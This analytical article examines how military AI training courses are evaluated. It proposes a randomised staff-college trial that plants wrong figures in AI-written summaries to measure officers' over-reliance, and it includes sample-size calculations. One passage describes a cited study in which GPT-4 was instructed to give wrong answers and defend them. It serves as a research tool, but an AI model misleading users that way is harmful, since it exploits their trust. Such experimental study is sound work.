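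Each module began and ended with the same short quiz, with a project in a simulated workplace in between. Quiz scores rose in both cohorts, and the gain in the second was statistically significant (p = .0002). People would be expected to score higher when they answer identical questions again after a lesson, so the gain shows that they learned either the material or just the answers to those questions.

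The researchers also gave trainees a general test of AI literacy before and after the course. The first cohort took a published test with questions such as which research fields belong to AI. For the second cohort, they dropped 17 questions they thought outdated, obscure or off topic and wrote 13 new ones. One of the old questions assumed that people understand irony better than AI does. Scores did not rise significantly on either version (p = .165 and p = .28).

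With so few trainees, this is weak evidence that the course taught nothing general. A before-and-after comparison of 13 people would usually miss a moderate gain. The average gain would have to be about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual gains to have an 80% chance of being detected. The first cohort's result is even less reliable, because the paper reports in one place that only 3 of the 13 took the final test and in another that 12 did.

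After the second cohort had finished, the researchers also discarded three questions, two of which trainees had answered worse after the course than before. This should have made the course look more effective, but the gain on the test was still not significant. One discarded question asked about the worst problem with AI systems whose workings are hidden. The most common answer marked wrong was that people may trust such a system's decisions without question, which describes automation bias. The researchers dropped the question because they found this answer plausible.

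The second cohort did significantly worse on questions about handling data after the course than before it. The researchers explain that trainees had practised these skills but had not learned much of the terminology. If so, the test partly measured vocabulary, and a sailor who could prepare good data might still fail it.

### A test built from work situations

The second course ended in a competition, with five intelligence specialists who had not taken the course as a comparison group. Four of the competition's tasks involved AI. In the first, competitors took and labelled photographs that could teach a ground robot to spot intruders, then answered open-ended questions about their choices. In another, they drove a robot around an enclosed space, collected images of objects such as footballs and used the images to train a recognition model. The researchers scored the model on how many objects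 it found and how many of its detections were correct.

The fourth task was a multiple-choice test about naval scenarios. In one, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only phrases like "mechanical issue". The right answer is that the model may learn poorly because the labels are inconsistent. The researchers compared this scenario test, the general test and the module quizzes by how well each correlated with the other three tasks.

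| Practical task | General AI literacy test | Module quizzes | Scenario test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing and labelling images | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Explaining the choices made | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Training a recognition model | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The scenario test correlated more strongly with two of the three tasks than the other measures did, and the researchers propose using such tests in place of general ones. But the correlations come from ten people. With so few, the 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers call the 0.61 significant, but it falls just short of the usual threshold (p is about .06). They may have used a larger group for that calculation. The paper's text also says that the general test predicted the open questions better, but its table shows the reverse.

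The scenario test correlated 0.74 with the general test and 0.80 with the quizzes, so all three seem to have measured much the same thing. Some of the apparent difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Trainees took the scenario test only once, after the course, so it can't show that the course improved their answers. The approach is still sensible, because a question about a realistic failure is closer to the job than one about which fields belong to AI. The next step would be to ask sailors what they would do, as well as what they think is going on. On a multiple-choice test, the officer would probably pick "check the figure against the annex" when she saw it, but at her desk she has to think of it herself.

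None of the four tasks recorded whether anyone accepted or rejected AI advice. Competitors prepared data, built a model and explained their work, but they never had to decide which AI reports to act on from a series in which some were right and some wrong. The researchers came closest when they asked the second cohort, in a background questionnaire, whether they had ever disagreed with an AI system, but they used the answers only to rank trainees' previous experience.

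### Why records of behaviour are rare

Small courses have evaluators but too few students to reliably detect a change in behavior. Suppose a course halved the share of officers who pass on a wrong figure, from 30% to 15%. An evaluator who tested each officer on one faulty summary would need about 120 trained and 120 untrained officers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The AI Technicians course took four years to train 59 people, and Savelka and colleagues changed its content every year, so they can't simply combine the cohorts.

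The large programmes have many participants but measure course completion rather than reliance on AI. Every Marine who finishes the online course will count towards the requirement, however they use Gemini afterwards. This may be reasonable for an administrator, who needs a number that is easy to collect and hard to dispute, but the service could meet its target in full without learning whether anyone checks Gemini's answers.

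Courses with more applicants than places also offer a comparison group that nobody seems to have used. The Air Force and MIT received more than 1,400 applications for the 200 places on a course for senior leaders, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator tackles challenge of cultivating, growing world-class AI workforce*. The organisers chose participants to get a varied group. If they had chosen randomly among suitable applicants, they could have compared those admitted with those not admitted months later. The waiting list for GenAI.mil training offers the same chance.

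Frequent moves probably make it harder to follow graduates, though none of the evaluators gives this as a reason. American officers change posts every few years, and staff college students leave for new units when they graduate. One of the instructors behind the wargame saw this as an advantage, because graduates would take the tool with them. But instructors at the college can't watch what those officers do, and their new commanders don't know how they worked before the course. The AI Technicians are an exception that supports this explanation, because they go on to work at a single Army center near the university, where the researchers could arrange to talk to their supervisors.

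Secrecy is only a partial obstacle to studying these courses. Michael said that secret work needs computers cut off from other networks, and outside researchers would have trouble getting records from those computers. But the department launched GenAI.mil on its unclassified networks, and international officers took part in the staff college wargame. A study of how people check summaries of public engineering reports would not require secret information.

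Research rules are a more concrete obstacle. For the MIT workshop study, Bagiati and colleagues needed approval from review boards at both the university and the Air Force, each participant's consent, and a commander's permission before they could invite anyone. These requirements are manageable for a questionnaire but harder to meet when researchers plant an error in an officer's work, because they learn little if the officer expects it. Employers who send fake phishing emails avoid the problem by treating the emails as routine security checks.

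Trained people would also be hard to trace through personnel records. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Defense Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. GAO recommended that the department make someone responsible for this, set a timetable and bring its staffing plans into line with each other. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its records by September 2026 and finish the work by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money. All three recommendations were still open in September 2025, with the third partly addressed.

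GAO examined how the department manages AI specialists, not whether courses change behavior. Even if the department does everything GAO asked, an officer who only reads AI summaries might not be counted.

The people who run the courses usually evaluate them too. Carnegie Mellon staff designed and tested the Navy and Army courses, MIT staff did the same for the Air Force, and one of the school's own professors wrote the account of the planners' module. They want to improve the next course, and questionnaires work well for that. Someone with less invested in the answer should judge whether the courses were worth giving.

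### Not measured or not published

Savelka and colleagues held focus groups with supervisors after graduates had settled into their jobs, to ask how well the training fitted the work. This is the closest any of these programmes has come to Kirkpatrick's third level. Their 2025 paper describes the method but leaves most of the focus-group findings for later publications. Those findings will be supervisors' opinions about the training, which may not cover whether a technician ever rejected a faulty output. Savelka and colleagues leave long-term job performance to future studies.

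The researchers in the Navy study say that performance on the applied tasks improved after training, but competitors did those tasks only once, so the claim must rest on a comparison with the five untrained specialists. The researchers promised to publish the competition results elsewhere. They also asked the first cohort about their confidence with robotics and machine learning, but the paper does not report the results. They did not set out to measure reliance. However, the modules had trainees make decisions with simulated AI systems, and the training software kept logs, so the data needed to measure reliance may exist.

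The staff college may be in a similar position. Students reviewed each of the agent's nine responses and sent back some clarifications. If the college kept those exchanges, an instructor could still count how often a staff group corrected the agent, though not how many errors the group missed.

Michael said that the department carries out case studies of what people use GenAI.mil for. Outsiders can't tell whether it has also compared trained and untrained users and kept the results private. An armed force has good reason to withhold such results, since an enemy could use a report that staff pass on a third of planted errors to decide where to plant its own. The lack of published results is therefore weaker evidence that no comparison was made than it would be for a school or hospital.

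Favorable accounts of military AI courses are easier to publish than unfavorable ones. The Army published the accounts of the planners' module and the wargame on its own website, and public affairs staff have little reason to quote a student who found the AI useless or caught it fabricating information. The public record therefore probably makes these courses look more successful, and less carefully examined, than they are.

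If a course's owner has the data, the officer's commander can ask to see them, perhaps through official channels that a university researcher doesn't have. If nobody collected any, he will have to test his own staff.

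## Designing a test of whether a staff course changes reliance

A commander can plant errors in his staff's work to see whether the staff catches them, but he can't tell whether a course helped without an untrained staff for comparison. A staff college can make that comparison by training some students now and the rest later. The US Army's Command and General Staff Officer Course lasts ten months, and its class of 2026 started with 966 students, according to the US military news report *Honored tradition opens 2026 Command and General Staff Officer Course* (DVIDS, 2025). The college divides students into numbered staff groups, which the U.S. Army's *Command and General Staff College graduates 950* (2025) lists beside prizewinners' names. If each group has 16 members, the college could randomly assign about 60 groups to earlier or later training.

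### A year with two tests

Thirty groups take the AI course in September, and the other thirty in May, after the last test. All 60 do a planning task in October and a similar one in April, about six months after the September course, a far longer gap than in the Chongqing trial. Few students would be missing in April, since Hauck (2026) reports in *CAC Commander emphasizes influence of a field grade officer at CGSOC graduation* that the class that started with 966 students had 951 graduates.

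Randomising individual students would require fewer people, but untrained students would pick up some of the course by talking to trained students in the same room. Students in different groups also talk, so everyone should take each test on the same day.

Each student gets a folder of reports on fictional bridges, roads and fuel points, with machine-written summaries on top, and uses them to enter 20 figures on a planning sheet. In the summaries, 16 of these figures are correct and four are deliberately wrong, and the reports contain the right answer to all 20. A student accepts a summary's figure by entering it on the sheet, and rejects it by entering something else, marking it as doubtful or leaving it out. The test therefore measures reliance without asking students whether they trust the summaries. A student's hit rate (H) is the share of the 16 correct figures she accepts, and her false-alarm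 rate (F) is the share of the four wrong ones she accepts.

The test can take much of its procedure from the physicians' trials in Lahore. In their trial of the coloured lights, Qazi and colleagues prepared ChatGPT's recommendations in advance and showed everyone the same text, so that skill at prompting could not affect the advice. They planned to shuffle the cases to stop participants from spotting a pattern, supervise the session, and use graders who did not know each physician's group.

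Prepared text rules out follow-up questions, which were the main thing the French workshop changed. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead had people chat with GPT-4, which was instructed to give wrong answers and stand by them if anyone objected. A student who sensibly asked such a model to reconsider would get the same wrong answer with a justification. For a course that teaches people to check sources, prepared text is the cleaner choice.

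In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The staff college should skip this step because asking for a first answer may itself change reliance.

Known right answers also make grading consistent. Gelot and Todorovic (2025) found that evaluators of two staff exercises lacked detailed benchmarks, timings and thresholds, which made their assessments hard to standardise.

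Since four seeded errors are too few to give each student a separate d′ and c, the evaluators can fit one equation to everyone's decisions:

z(chance of accepting a figure) = d′ × x − c

Here x is ½ for a right figure and −½ for a wrong one. The equation restates the formulas for d′ and c in a form that lets evaluators estimate both measures for the trained and untrained groups together, while allowing for differences between students and between staff groups. They can then see whether the course changed d′, c or both.

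### How many officers the test needs

Suppose that untrained students accept half of the wrong figures, and the college wants to detect a fall to 40%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. The number of decisions about wrong figures that each arm of the trial then needs is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

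The 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the test should detect.

With four errors per student, 384 decisions would take 96 students per arm if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because a student who checks one figure is more likely to check the next. If two decisions by the same student have a correlation of 0.3, the college must multiply the 96 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, which gives about 183 students per arm. The 0.3 is a guess, and at 0.5 the number would be 240, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation is worth running first.

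Planting eight errors per student would cut the requirement only from 183 to about 149, and no number of errors would bring it below 115. Eight wrong figures out of 20 would also reveal to students that they were being tested.

Randomising whole staff groups increases the sample size needed, because members share an instructor and influence each other. If the average scores of two members of a group correlate at 0.05, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (16 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.75, and each arm needs about 320 students, or 20 groups of 16. At 0.1, each arm needs about 458, which would take nearly the whole college.

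Most military cohorts are much smaller. Just over 120 people graduated from the School of Advanced Military Studies in May 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *SAMS graduates prepared for war's changes, pace* (2026). The table shows how far over-reliance would have to fall from 50% for a test of each cohort to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming four errors per student and correlations of 0.3 and 0.05.

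| Who takes part | Students per arm | Randomising individuals | Randomising staff groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students, as in the staff college wargame | 16 | To 19% | Not possible with one group per arm |
| One year of the School of Advanced Military Studies | 60 | To 33% | To 28% |
| Five years of that school | 300 | To 42% | To 40% |
| One year of the staff course | 475 | To 44% | To 42% |
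| Two years of the staff course | 950 | To 46% | To 44% |

The 28% is optimistic, because four groups per arm are too few to show how much groups normally differ.

A small school could reach the 10-point target by pooling five years of students, but by then the models and the course would have changed. The staff course adopted a new curriculum for the class of 2026 alone, according to DVIDS. Pooling several colleges in the same year avoids this problem. Each college would randomise its own groups and use the same folder, and the evaluators would compare trained with untrained students within each college before averaging the results across colleges. This would give an average for several courses, which is less useful to a college that wants to know about its own.

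The physicians' trial planned for only 25 people per arm, and its registration, *Trust or Verify*, listed 8 percentage points as the smallest difference the trial could detect. Graders gave each physician a percentage score on six whole cases, which provides more information than four yes-or-no decisions. The college could grade whole briefs too, but the score would reflect general skill at staff work as well as reliance.

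It is also easier to detect a fall in F than to identify its cause. Suppose untrained students accept 90% of the sound figures. If the course only makes them warier, a fall in F from 50% to 40% would come with a fall in H from 90% to about 85%. With 183 students per arm, randomised individually, the test would miss that fall in H about a quarter of the time. By a rough calculation, it would reliably detect only a gain in d′ of 0.4 or more. A test using the whole staff course, randomised by groups, could detect a gain of about 0.3. The German phishing tutorial's gain, even after four months, was large enough for either test to detect, but the French workshop's was too small to detect reliably. A college could therefore learn that its graduates pass on fewer wrong figures without learning whether they judge better or just reject more.

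### Choosing the errors

The 50% starting point depends on which errors the evaluators plant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's answer and its citations. When the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly resisted its answer 92% of the time if none of the citations seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time if at least one did. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, and those who already believed the answer may have been more likely to say it was. Even so, the college should give some of its wrong figures a page reference and others none.

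Errors that are too easy to spot make the test less sensitive. If untrained students accepted only 10% of them, a course that cut over-reliance by a fifth would bring that to 8%, and detecting the difference would take about 3,200 decisions per arm instead of 384. Errors that nobody can catch are no more useful. Last year's graduates or the instructors could try out a larger set of errors first, so that the evaluators can drop both kinds.

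Too many errors make people suspicious, and one in five figures on the October sheet is wrong. In April, the college could plant a single error among the 20 figures and cut the time to an hour. This would be closer to her situation with the 70 tonnes, but each student would make only one decision about a wrong figure, so the test would need 384 students per arm, before allowing for staff groups.

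The hurry in April also makes the two tests harder to compare. If trained students do worse than they did in October, they may have forgotten the course or run out of time. The gap between trained and untrained students in April is still a fair measure of the course's effect under time pressure six months later.

### Keeping the purpose quiet

Students who have just finished an AI course will be suspicious of a task with AI summaries, and suspicion alone could lower F. The untrained groups would have less reason to be on guard, so the course would look more effective than it was. The college can hide the purpose by making the task one of the year's ordinary planning exercises and by planting a few errors in notes that people wrote. Those errors would also show whether trained students check everything more carefully or only what a machine produced. At the end, each student should write down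 what she thinks the exercise was for, so the evaluators can check whether the result holds when they exclude those who guessed its purpose.

A public registration can reveal to staff what the test measures. The registry page for *Trust or Verify* hid the number of flawed cases, but its title contained "automation bias" and its public description mentioned deliberate flaws. The college could register a neutral title and keep the rest private until after April.

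Consent is harder to reconcile with secrecy. The college could ask students in August for permission to use their exercises in research, and tell them that some will contain planted difficulties without saying where. Review boards sometimes accept this if students receive a full explanation afterward.

The college has to wait until after the April test to explain the errors, because telling students in October which wrong figures they missed would be a lesson, and the spacecraft experiment suggests it might be a better one than the course. Even without feedback, some untrained students will find an error in October and be more careful in April, which would shrink the difference between the arms. The college can measure this effect by excusing a random third of the groups from the October test. The bridges should be fictional because the college also has a duty not to leave anyone with a false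 belief.

Secrecy rules are a smaller obstacle to this design than to a study of live use because the summaries are prepared text. A headquarters that works with classified material could run the test on paper in a secure room and release only the counts. If it doesn't want an enemy to know how many errors its staff let through, it can publish the change in d′ and c and withhold the starting rates. At the staff college, 120 of the students come from other countries, which is another reason to use a folder that anyone may read.

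### Logs of real use

Records of what officers do in the software would cost less than a test and cover real work. *Evaluation Methods at Each Level* (2024), a job aid from Kirkpatrick Partners, the firm that promotes Kirkpatrick's model, lists system usage as a data source for evaluating training. It also lists mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to see how staff behave. A seeded error in an ordinary exercise works in much the same way.

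*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* gives examples of logged behaviour that can indicate overreliance. A browser extension recorded the clicks, scrolling, copying and pasting of 77 people as they used a chatbot to summarise an article, plan a trip and rank survival equipment. On the trip task, people who adopted many of the planted errors pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing them. People who adopted few pasted one to three a minute and sometimes revised them. None of the most over-reliant people read the task carefully at the start.

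Other signs are easy to misread. On the survival task, only heavily over-reliant participants paused for a long time and then typed a message to the chatbot. Some of them had doubted the answer, argued with the model and let it persuade them. Counting pauses or follow-up questions as signs of care would have misclassified these people as careful.

The researchers could link such patterns to over-reliance only because they had planted the errors and knew the right answers. They point out that haste, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. Their software sorted the recordings into 154 clusters, of which 18 stood out as high or low in over-reliance, so the patterns need checking on new people.

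For the staff officer, the most useful record would be whether she opened the annex before reusing a figure from the summary. She may have a good reason to skip it, such as already knowing the bridge, or she may open it and read the wrong line. The college could record this during the October and April tests and check how closely opening the annex correlates with catching errors. If the link is strong, the same record from daily work would be a reasonable substitute for a test.

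Auditors could add correct answers to the logs by checking a random sample of the figures that officers forwarded. But if 2% of the model's figures are wrong, they would have to check about 19,200 per arm to find 384 errors. The analysis must also include officers who stopped using the tool. If the course led the most careful officers to stop, comparing only the remaining users could make a useful course look harmful.

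### Who would run it

Military training policy already calls for this kind of evidence. The U.S. Coast Guard's evaluation procedure, for example, includes Kirkpatrick's third level, which covers behaviour on the job. In practice, no office tends to be responsible for collecting it. Way (2022), a lieutenant-colonel studying at the Canadian Forces College, argues in *Training Evaluation in the Canadian Armed Forces* that trainers measure the reactions and learning they control, senior leaders look at results for the organisation, and nobody takes charge of evaluating behaviour.

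Tools for evaluating courses have also favoured opinion surveys. An old job aid from TRADOC, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, told evaluators to calculate the sample size they needed and then survey a course's graduates by email. Evaluators could just as easily email graduates a planning sheet, though those who had time to complete it might not be typical.

Some British defence staff do similar work, collecting data on how well training prepares people for their jobs, usually on behalf of the authority that sets the training requirement. The Defence Centre for Training Support runs a two-day course for them called *External Validation*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Assurance of Training in Defence* (2024) requires assessments to be valid, reliable and consistent. It also requires an annual internal audit of training and says that another defence organisation should audit it every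 three to five years. An AI course could probably pass these audits with a well-run quiz, because the auditors' example of a failure is an assessment whose results nobody has analysed. If the authority that sets the requirement also asked for H and F, its validation team could run the October and April tests, so the instructors would not have to evaluate their own course.
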